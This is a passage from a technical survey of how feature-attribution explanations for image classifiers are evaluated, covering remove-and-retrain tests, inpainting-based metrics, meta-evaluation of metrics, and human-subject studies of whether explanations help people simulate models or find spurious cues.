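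Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), makes the erased images familiar to the network by training it on them. In every training and test image, they replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, then trained a new network from scratch. If the map is good, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply. They trained five networks for each condition to average out chance differences.

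The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and a ranking that deliberately put the 12 useless features first. As features were removed in that order, accuracy fell quickly if the model was not retrained, as if the ranking were good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was the worst possible.

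On three large image datasets, removing the pixels chosen by any of the best-known techniques (the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation) reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every level of removal tested. An edge detector did at least as well as any of them. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants did far better than chance: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps.

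### What retraining measures

Retraining solves one problem but introduces others. The map explains the original network, not the retrained one, which can learn from anything left in the data. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a duplicated feature is gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the positions of the missing pixels also carry information. If a map outlines a bird perfectly, for example, erasing the bird leaves a gap whose shape the retrained network can use to identify it.

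Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a counterexample to ROAR in which each input consists of two random bits and the label equals the first. If a map marks the second bit as important, ROAR removes that bit, and a new network can still predict the label from the first. A map that always ranks the first bit highest, whatever model it explains, leaves the new network able only to guess, and so gets the best possible score. Here ROAR measures where the information is in the data, which may differ from what the model used.

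Song and colleagues found that the shape of the erased region matters a great deal. Using photographs of 200 bird species, they compared two ways of removing pixels at random, neither of which involves a model.

| Share removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but not a large hole, so techniques with smooth, blob-like maps have an advantage. Slightly blurring the maps improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, although blurring adds no information about the model. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the clues left by the shape of the erased region. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features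 with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that its technique, InputIBA, scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR until the researchers smoothed its maps.

Blurring is sometimes legitimate because it can cancel noise and reveal which region mattered, as it did for some gradient-based maps in the grid pointing game. Noise reduction is a less plausible explanation for the difference between scattered pixels and a rectangle, because there was no signal to reveal.

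### The 2025 critique: signs and leftover information

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* attributes the poor results of Integrated Gradients and similar techniques to a different cause, which it calls residual information. ROAR gives a good score only if the map finds every feature that is useful for the task. A trained model may not use all of them, and the new network can still learn from the features it ignored. The paper's main example concerns negative scores.

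A vertical stroke can occur in both 1s and 7s. In an image of a 1, the stroke is the main evidence for the label, so it gets a high score and ROAR erases it. In an image of a 7, it is evidence for the wrong label, so it gets a negative score, ranks at the bottom and is not erased. Only the 7s in the altered dataset still have the stroke, so a new network can use it to recognise them. Accuracy therefore stays high and the technique scores poorly, even though its map was right about both images. The critique proves that the stroke becomes more informative about the label in this way, under the simplifying assumption that ROAR erases it from every image of the other class.

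An accurate map can give negative values to parts of the object itself. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the score for "7" and 2 to the score for "1", and both scores would otherwise be 0. The feature raises the score for "7" but lowers its probability from 0.50 to 0.27, because the probability depends on how the two scores compare.

One fix is to rank pixels by the size of their scores and ignore the signs. The critique's preferred fix is to reverse the procedure, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and erasing the rest, so a good map should preserve accuracy. The critique also proposes a faster version that keeps the original network and retrains only its final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

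The table gives accuracy after erasing 90% of the pixels. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) each had a different network.

| Test | Dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain (lower is better) | MNIST | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| | STL-10 | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
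| Keep and retrain (higher is better) | MNIST | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| | STL-10 | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |
| Keep and retrain the last layer (higher is better) | MNIST | 32.9% | 59.2% | 74.2% | 96.5% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |
| | STL-10 | 15.3% | 19.2% | 19.6% | 36.3% |

The first three rows reproduce Hooker and colleagues' finding that the techniques do no better than random removal. When the experimenters kept the top-ranked pixels instead, all three techniques beat random selection, and Integrated Gradients did best on every dataset. Its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 under full retraining was smaller than the variation between runs.

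The MNIST results show the problem with ROAR most clearly. Models reached 99.0% accuracy with only the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, and 97.0% with only the 10% it ranked lowest.

The case for the replacements is weaker than the table suggests. The critique judges the tests partly by whether they rank Integrated Gradients above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above the gradient, the order its researchers expect from theory. A test chosen because it confirms an expected ranking is not independent evidence for that ranking. The positions of the surviving pixels can also reveal the label. If a technique marked the top left corner of every 7 and the top right corner of every 1, a new classifier could learn the labels from the corners alone, and the technique would score very well on a test that keeps its chosen pixels.

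Retraining only the last layer keeps the model closer to the one the map explains, but it brings back some of the original difficulty. When random pixels were erased from MNIST images, accuracy was 78.6% after full retraining and 32.9% after retraining only the last layer, probably in large part because the frozen layers process erased images poorly.

Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top pixels, but rejected the test because it hardly separated the techniques. The critique replies that their comparison mixed signed maps with squared ones, which exaggerated the differences under ROAR. Signs don't fully explain those differences, though, because Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a map lifted it only slightly above chance, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Those two techniques also tended to erase whole objects, so the advantage of large holes may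 explain some of their success.

On ImageNet, in the tests that needed less computation, Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet-50 but, surprisingly, no better than random on Swin-T, a vision transformer. The critique suggests that opposing effects may cancel along the straight path from the baseline to the input. For $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, both features score zero although each affects the output. Adding noise to the points along the path gave good results on Swin-T. The example does not explain this improvement, because noise that averages to zero leaves both expected scores at zero.

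### Painting over the removed regions

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to replace a region with realistic content instead of erasing it. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the 10% to 50% of a photograph that the explanation map ranks highest. They prompt the generator with the name of the classifier's second-ranked class. If the map found the right region, the classifier should now assign the repainted photograph to that class. A change to any other class counts as a failure, which excludes odd predictions, such as "jigsaw puzzle", that erased images often cause.

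A success does not earn full marks automatically. Cohen and colleagues compute a new map for the repainted image and multiply the success by

$$w = \frac{|T' \cap (T \cup M)|}{|T'|}$$

where $M$ is the repainted region, and $T$ and $T'$ are the top-ranked pixels for the second class before and after repainting. The weight is high if the new evidence lies where the generator painted or where evidence for that class already existed.

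To compare their test with older ones, they measured how far each test separated real techniques from random maps. They scaled each test's scores to between 0 and 1, then took the distance between the random map's score and the average score of the real techniques.

| Way of altering the image | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
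| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Repainting gave the widest separation on the three convolutional networks, though its advantage over blurring was small on ResNet-50. On the transformer, blurring gave slightly wider separation.

Some of the separation may come from the weight $w$. If the random maps are redrawn each time, the expected weight at the 10% level is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, even when the repainting succeeds. A useless map that always highlighted the centre of the image would get a weight of 1. Cohen and colleagues report that the techniques' scores were closer together without the weight. The measure of separation also assumes that the real techniques should score far from random, which is what a removal test is meant to check.

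The older tests all ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks, but the repainting test ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based technique, first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did well on the older tests only because its scattered pixels produced stranger images. But the generator cannot repaint isolated pixels well, so their test first merges each map into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which may give coarse maps an advantage. In a study with 22 participants, people overwhelmingly preferred the maps that the new test ranked first, which is evidence that those maps are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model.

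The test works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which for ResNet-50 and VGG means 661 of ImageNet's 1,000. Cohen and colleagues stopped at half the image because beyond that the generator often just adds a second object. This could also happen in a smaller region, where a convincing cat painted into the background might change the prediction from "dog" to "cat" even if the map had missed the dog entirely.

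## Metrics, and tests of the metrics themselves

A pass-or-fail check can rule out an explanation technique, but a developer choosing among the techniques that pass needs a metric to rank them. Deletion and insertion curves already provide scores for one purpose. Many other metrics exist, and Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on which to use. Because a ranking is only as good as the metric behind it, researchers have begun to test the metrics too.

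### Four metrics

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measures how well a map predicts the effect of changing the input. If $I$ is a random vector that the experimenter subtracts from the input $x$, then

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top E(f, x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the change in output that the map predicts, with each score treated as a rate of change. The rest is the change that actually occurs. The metric is 0 for a perfect map.

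The experimenter chooses how $I$ varies, and this choice determines which map is best. Yeh and colleagues proved that the best map is the gradient if $I$ changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount. If $I$ sets one feature at a time to zero, the best map multiplied by the input gives the effect of removing each feature. With another choice of $I$, this product gives Shapley values. A ranking by infidelity therefore depends partly on the experimenter's definition of importance.

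Maximum sensitivity, from the same paper, measures how far a map can move when the input changes by no more than a small distance $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS} = \max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le r} \lVert E(f, y) - E(f, x) \rVert$$

Lower max-sensitivity is better, but a map that never changes scores a perfect 0 whatever the model does. Yeh and colleagues therefore use the metric alongside infidelity, and show that moderate smoothing can improve both. Software usually estimates the maximum from a random sample of nearby inputs, which can miss the worst case, such as the faint input changes that Dombrowski and colleagues found by deliberate search.

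The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on an object that people have labelled. For $N$ images with labelled regions $B_n$, the result is the share of hits:

$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_p E_p(f, x_n) \in B_n\big]$$

This version uses only the peak attribution, unlike the grid pointing game described earlier, which adds up all the positive attribution. It measures plausibility, and is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the labelled object.

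Entropy measures how widely a map spreads its attribution. If $p_i = |E_i| / \sum_j |E_j|$ is feature $i$'s share of the total, then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i$$

The result is 0 if one feature has all the attribution and $\log d$ if all $d$ features have equal shares. Low entropy means a concentrated map, which is easier to read. (The entropy in Efficient MPRT is a different quantity, based on how many pixels have scores in each range.)

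The small model from earlier, $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ with input $(1, 2)$, shows how the four metrics can disagree. In the table, $I$ removes one randomly chosen feature, $r$ is 0.01, and $x_1$ is the labelled object.

| Metric | Better | Gradient (3, 1) | Input times gradient (3, 2) | Copy of the input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Lower | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Lower | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
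| Pointing game | Hit | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| Entropy | Lower | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Even the copy of the input beats input times gradient on two of the four metrics. If the label were on $x_2$ instead, the copy would also be the only map to score a hit.

Input times gradient does worse than the gradient on infidelity because its scores are already contributions to the output, and the formula multiplies them by the change in the input a second time. Yeh and colleagues recommend evaluating the two kinds of map separately. An adapted formula, which adds up the scores of the removed features, ranks input times gradient first, as the removal-based metric did in the earlier table.

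### Inconsistent faithfulness scores

In psychology, researchers test whether different examiners rank the same people in the same order. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to explanations, treating each image as an examiner and the explanation techniques as the people being ranked. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy, then scored four techniques and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. The techniques were the size of the gradient, input times gradient, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to LRP.

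Tomsett and colleagues used three metrics of faithfulness. Two replace pixels cumulatively and measure the average fall in the output, one starting with the most relevant pixels and the other with the least relevant. The third replaces one pixel at a time and calculates the correlation between the falls in the output and the map's scores for those pixels. They tried each metric with two replacements, the average colour and random colours.

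To measure agreement between images, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings for every image give 1, and random rankings give 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easier to place consistently. With average-colour replacement and no edge detector, the single-pixel metric reached only 0.04.

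When a metric's ranking of techniques varies widely between images, a technique's average score is a poor predictor of how good its map will be for the next image. The metric is not necessarily faulty, because one technique might really be better for frogs and another for ships.

Other results are harder to excuse. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, input times gradient ranked highest with the average colour, but DeepSHAP ranked highest with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the order reversed. The edge detector, which does not use the network, and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and input times gradient did worst. Tomsett and colleagues explain that the top two methods give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and that painting over such areas removes little information.

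The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. Depending on the technique, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and the most-relevant-first metric ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. The two cumulative metrics should be negatively correlated, because a good map causes a large fall when the most relevant pixels change first and a small fall when they change last. But their correlations were all positive, between 0.11 and 0.77, probably because some images lose their predicted class easily whichever pixels change, so the scores partly depend on the image.

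Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset. They present their results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are, and recommend running the same checks on any new model before relying on a metric.

### One changed weight and the pointing game

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tested the pointing game on a model simple enough that the correct explanation is known. They trained a sparse linear classifier on MNIST, drew a box around each digit, and explained the classifier's predictions with input times gradient, which is exact for a linear model. The explanation's peak fell inside the box every time.

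They then changed the weight on the top left pixel by the same amount for every class, so that this pixel always made the largest contribution. All the class scores rose equally, so no prediction changed.

| | Original model | After changing the corner weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.51% | 79.51% |
| Pointing game | 100% | 0% |

The explanation was exact in both cases, so its drop from a perfect score to zero cannot reflect a change in faithfulness. The score dropped because the explanation correctly showed that the model gave a large weight to an empty corner.

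The problem comes from explaining a single class score, as it did with the two probes that always gave the same predictions. A map of the difference between two scores would assign zero to the corner, but a developer using the usual single-score maps would still have the problem.

Wang and Wang also created a case where a map that misses the object could be correct. They made imperceptible changes to ImageNet photographs so that an untrained VGG-16 classified 99.96% of them correctly. The Grad-CAM maps for these photographs looked poor, but they might have been faithful, because the network had never learned to recognise objects.

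Metrics based on removal had a different problem. When Wang and Wang deleted pixels from photographs, deleting them at random at first lowered VGG-16's score faster than deleting them in the order Grad-CAM ranked them. Deleting random pixels within the region Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered it faster still. The drop in score therefore depended on how scattered the deleted pixels were as well as where they were, which gives an advantage to any technique with speckled maps.

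### MetaQuantus

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) turned such checks into a general procedure, MetaQuantus, that scores the metrics themselves. It requires a metric's scores to stay steady after a minor change, which leaves the prediction the same, and to differ after a disruptive change, which alters the prediction. The repaired weight-randomisation tests had to meet the same two requirements earlier.

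For example, the experimenter can multiply every weight in the network by random numbers centred on 1. The change is minor if these numbers have a standard deviation of 0.001 and disruptive if they have one of 2. A second version of the test adds weak or strong noise to the input.

MetaQuantus checks each requirement in two ways. A statistical test compares the metric's scores before and after the change and returns a p-value, which is high when the two sets of scores are similar. The procedure also looks at rankings. After a minor change, it counts how often each explanation technique keeps its rank, and after a disruptive one, how often a score gets worse. The overall result is the average

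$$\mathrm{MC} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(P_{\text{minor}} + (1 - P_{\text{disrupt}}) + R_{\text{minor}} + R_{\text{disrupt}}\big)$$

where $P$ is the average p-value and $R$ is the share of rankings or scores that behaved as required. The maximum is 1.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet with three explanation techniques. The table shows six of them. The paired figures come from the two versions of the test, one that changes the input and one that changes the model.

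| Metric | Overall | Ranks kept after a minor change | Scores that moved as required after disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, a removal test | 0.698 | 0.71 and 0.72 | 0.57 and 0.86 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.697 | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.72 and 0.54 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.94 and 0.92 | 0.45 and 0.02 |
| Entropy | 0.562 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.23 and 0.12 |
| Pointing game | 0.537 | 0.90 and 0.94 | 0.20 and 0.03 |
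| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.34 and 0.33 | 0.47 and 0.55 |

Faithfulness correlation compares the scores of random groups of features with the effect of removing each group. When it was used to rank three techniques, changes too small to alter a prediction left each technique in the same rank almost exactly a third of the time on average, which is what random shuffling would produce.

The low figures for entropy and the pointing game are more debatable. Entropy measures only how spread out a map is, and there is no obvious reason why disrupting a network should make its maps less concentrated. The pointing game scores each map as a hit or a miss, so a map that missed before the disruption cannot score worse after it.

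None of the ten metrics came close to the maximum of 1, but part of the shortfall comes from the formula. If faint noise is as likely to raise a metric's scores as to lower them, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Sixteen of the 20 values of $P_{\text{minor}}$ lay between 0.39 and 0.59. A good metric would therefore be expected to score about 0.88 overall.

Hedström and colleagues state that the procedure measures reliability and cannot show whether a metric measures what it should. For example, a metric that was just the model's confidence in its original prediction would do well, because faint noise would hardly change it and disruption would lower it. It would still be useless, since it doesn't depend on the explanation at all.

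### Changing the winner by changing the settings

Removal tests require many choices, and Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed that someone could use those choices to control which technique scores best. They compared three techniques on a small network for MNIST. They measured the area under a deletion curve, where lower is better, and replaced 28 pixels at a time. In one run they replaced the pixels with uniform noise and in the other with a blurred copy of the image.

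| Technique | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Plain gradient | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

The plain gradient ranks first and LRP last when the replacement is noise, but LRP ranks first when the replacement is blurring. Both replacements are common in published work, so a paper could report either column without raising suspicion.

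The black background may be part of the reason. The gradient can rank background pixels highly, and filling these with noise adds bright specks that could disrupt the network's predictions. Blurring leaves most of the background black.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of three settings: the replacement, the number of pixels per step and whether to normalise the map. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three techniques rank first. The ranking was harder to manipulate on ImageNet, where the plain gradient stayed first in every comparison they reported, although they could almost eliminate its lead over Kernel SHAP.

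They also lowered the scores of individual techniques, for example from 23.94 to 8.01 for Kernel SHAP on MNIST. These drops are less impressive than the reversals because the area appears to be a sum over steps, so replacing more pixels at a time would lower every technique's score.

The proposed remedy is to rank the techniques under every combination of settings and average the ranks. On MNIST, this puts LRP first and the plain gradient last, although the gradient ranked first under the original settings. Across all four datasets, the averages were 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for Kernel SHAP and 0.41 for the gradient, where lower is better. The first two are too close to separate, given standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31.

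The ImageNet result is also puzzling, because the gradient had the worst average rank there despite winning all the printed comparisons. Both can be true, since those comparisons cover only a few of the 18 combinations, but readers cannot check this. The researcher must also choose which combinations to average, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice could make manipulation easier.

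### Scoring a map against its inverse

A metric's raw score can be hard to interpret even when the settings are fixed. A deletion score of 0.3 might be excellent for one photograph but ordinary for another where almost any ranking of the pixels would score as well. The usual solution is to compare the map's score with that of a random map, but a single random map gives a noisy baseline, and scoring many takes a lot of computation.

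Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, compare a map with its own reverse. The reversed map contains the same scores, but the highest score goes to the feature that had the lowest, and so on. For example, $(0.1, -0.1, 9, 4)$ becomes $(4, 9, -0.1, 0.1)$. If $q$ is the metric, the quality gap estimate is

$$\mathrm{QGE} = q(E) - q(E_{\text{inv}})$$

A value near 0 means the order of the features hardly matters or the map is about average. In the earlier bird example, deleting the patches in the best order gave an area of 0.24, and the reverse order gave 0.66. The gap is −0.42, which is good because lower areas are better.

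Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with so few features that they could score every possible ranking. The larger had 10 features, which gives 3,628,800 rankings, and the other had 9. On the larger dataset, the new score put 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the original metric. Comparing each explanation with random maps took more than six maps to match this, whereas comparing it with its inverse takes only one extra evaluation.

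The method makes scores easier to compare between images, but it does not correct a faulty metric. If switching from noise to blurring changes $q$, it can change the gap too. The method is also uninformative for entropy, because reversing a map only rearranges its scores. The entropy stays the same, so the gap is always 0.

### Criteria for a good metric

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, start from the choice a user faces when explanations conflict. In their example, a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes. SHAP counts the patient's body mass index as evidence against the prediction, and Integrated Gradients counts it as evidence in favour. Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for any metric that is meant to settle such disputes, at least for data in tables:

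- The best explanation should be able to vary from one input to another.
- It should be able to vary from one model to another.
- The score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

They argue that six metrics that compare an explanation with a "correct" one break the first two principles. For a linear model, researchers often treat the coefficients as the correct explanation for every input. Metrics that compare only ranks and signs then give an explanation the same score whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature is almost irrelevant in one model and nearly as important as the first in the other.

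The objection about inputs is weaker. A linear model's sensitivity to each feature is the same for every input, so an explanation meant to show sensitivity should be the same too. It should vary only if it is meant to show each feature's contribution to the output.

The third principle, the most demanding, rules out metrics that artificially change important features and measure the effect on the output. This would exclude infidelity and most removal tests. Rawal and colleagues suspect that such metrics favour techniques that make similar artificial changes. The proofs by Yeh and colleagues support this, since they show that a different technique is best for each choice of change.

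Their alternative, AXE, uses real data to measure how well the model's output can be predicted from only the features that an explanation ranks highest. One purpose is to detect fairwashing, in which a company manipulates an explanation to hide the model's use of a protected attribute such as race.

A feature can predict a model's output even if the model does not use it. Suppose a model relies only on race, and postcode closely matches race in the data. An explanation that attributed the output to postcode could score almost as well as the correct one. Removal tests avoid this error because changing the postcode would not change the output, but when features are strongly correlated, these tests create combinations that may never occur.

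### Ties in the pointing game

A choice in a metric's code can also affect the ranking. *Playing the Network Backward* examined how the Quantus toolkit handles ties in the pointing game. LIME and Kernel SHAP usually give every pixel in a patch, or superpixel, the same score, so about 1,000 pixels tie for the top score, whereas most other maps have a single highest pixel. Quantus counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object, even if the patch barely touches it.

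The paper rescored the maps in two ways. The first picks one pixel at random from those tied for the highest value. The second averages each map over 16-by-16-pixel squares before finding the peak, which makes all the maps equally coarse. The table compares the results with those of the best-known competing methods on 565 ImageNet photographs. LRP-γ is the version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

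| Network | Technique | Any tied pixel | One tied pixel at random | 16-by-16 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Kernel SHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| | LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| | LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| VGG-16 | Kernel SHAP | 0.954 | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| | LIME | 0.972 | 0.826 | 0.899 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.920 |
| ResNet-50 | Kernel SHAP | 0.965 | 0.825 | 0.912 |
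| | LIME | 0.926 | 0.729 | 0.844 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.959 |

A superpixel technique led on all three networks under the original rule. Drawing one pixel removed most of its lead, and another technique in the table was then clearly ahead on the two networks other than VGG-16. When the maps were equally coarse, that other technique led on all three networks.

Coarseness mattered for other techniques too. On VGG-16, LRP-γ scored 0.692 with its original maps and 0.908 with the averaged ones, because averaging prevents a single stray pixel from determining the result. The averaged version seems the fairest of the three for comparing techniques, although it no longer tests whether a map can locate anything smaller than a square.

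The same paper shows that tuning a technique to one metric can worsen its results on others. On ViT-B/16, the paper's own technique initially placed 51% of its attribution on the labelled object and had a maximum sensitivity of 0.166. Settings chosen for better localisation raised the share on the object to 71%, but maximum sensitivity rose to 0.729 and the technique did worse in the removal test.

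## Behavioural assessment: what people can do with an explanation

Behavioural assessment gives people a task that requires some understanding of a model and measures how much better they do it with an explanation than without one. This is useful because a map can score well on a metric and still not help the doctor who reads it.

In simulation tasks, people predict the model's output, either for a new input (forward simulation) or for an altered version of an input whose output they have already seen (counterfactual simulation). In other tasks, people try to find a change that would alter the output, choose between models or find a defect. The experimenter can check the answers against the model.

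Asking people which map they prefer, as Cohen and colleagues did to support their repainting test, measures plausibility instead. A map that people like may not help them, and one of the first carefully controlled simulation studies directly compared preference with helpfulness.

### A controlled simulation test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that a careless simulation test gives away the answer. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it can name the output without understanding the model. In their forward test, people therefore see explanations for one set of inputs and predict the model's outputs for another. In their counterfactual test, people predict the outputs for altered copies of the explained inputs. Hase and Bansal compared each person's accuracy before and after seeing explanations. They also balanced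 the questions so that guessing the true label would match the model's output only half the time, and required an answer to every question so that a technique could not benefit from explaining only a few easy cases.

Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about two neural networks. One network judged film reviews, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, the study tested Anchor (a rule that makes the prediction very likely), Prototype (a similar known example), Decision Boundary (a series of edits that flips the prediction) and a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

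| Technique | Film reviews | Income data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Combination | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 estimates, about one would reach that level by chance even if no explanation helped. But the study could easily have missed real benefits, because the margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way. People also saw the same material twice, and no group saw it twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

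Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, from 1 to 7. These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but produced no clear improvement.

An explanation can be accurate and still not help. In one question, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so participants could not use it to work out that the prediction would become negative. Across all the techniques, participants got 7 of 13 answers to this question right.

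### Finding a defect

Finding a defect can be harder than predicting an output, because users may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who must check a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

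They recreated this situation by adding a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and the images were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees or photographs of dogs. They then measured how strongly each network relied on the cue. If $x_c$ is the image $x$ with the cue added, $\hat{y}$ is the network's prediction and $j$ is the class linked to the cue, the score is

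$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big(\hat{y}(x_c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

A network counted as defective if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other images into class $j$, and as normal if every cue moved less than 10% of other images into each class. This shift in predictions is more direct evidence that a network relies on the cue than high accuracy on the altered data is.

Before involving people, they compared attribution maps using SSIM. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays, averaged over five networks of each kind. "Other three" means the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

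| Maps compared | Better | Tag, other three | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, other three | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network on images with the cue, and a map of the cue alone (K-SSD) | Higher | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Defective and normal networks on images without the cue (CCM) | Lower | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.64 |
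| Defective and normal networks on images with the cue (FAM) | Lower | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.49 | 0.51 |

The first row represents a user who already suspects the cue and looks at images that contain it. The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but not the blur. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 weight test, did best on the tag.

The maps also raised false alarms, often highlighting a tag in the image when a normal network did not use it. For dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks resembled a map of the tag alone more closely (0.76) than those of the defective networks did (0.71).

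The second row represents a user who doesn't know about the cue and sees only ordinary images. A high value means that the defective network's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the defect, but most of the values are low. By their own rule of thumb, an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 is only weak similarity. To interpret these values, we would need to know how similar the maps of two normal networks are. Denain and Steinhardt later included this comparison in their test of anomalous models.

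The study also tested two techniques that do not produce maps. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", which the user defines by collecting example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, but not the blur. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the defect. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected the model's error on a given image. For an image with a tag, the top-ranked training images also tended to have tags, but the user would have to choose a tagged image to see this. When the network was defective, more of the top-ranked images came from the correct class, which could make the network look more trustworthy.

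### What 200 participants did with the explanations

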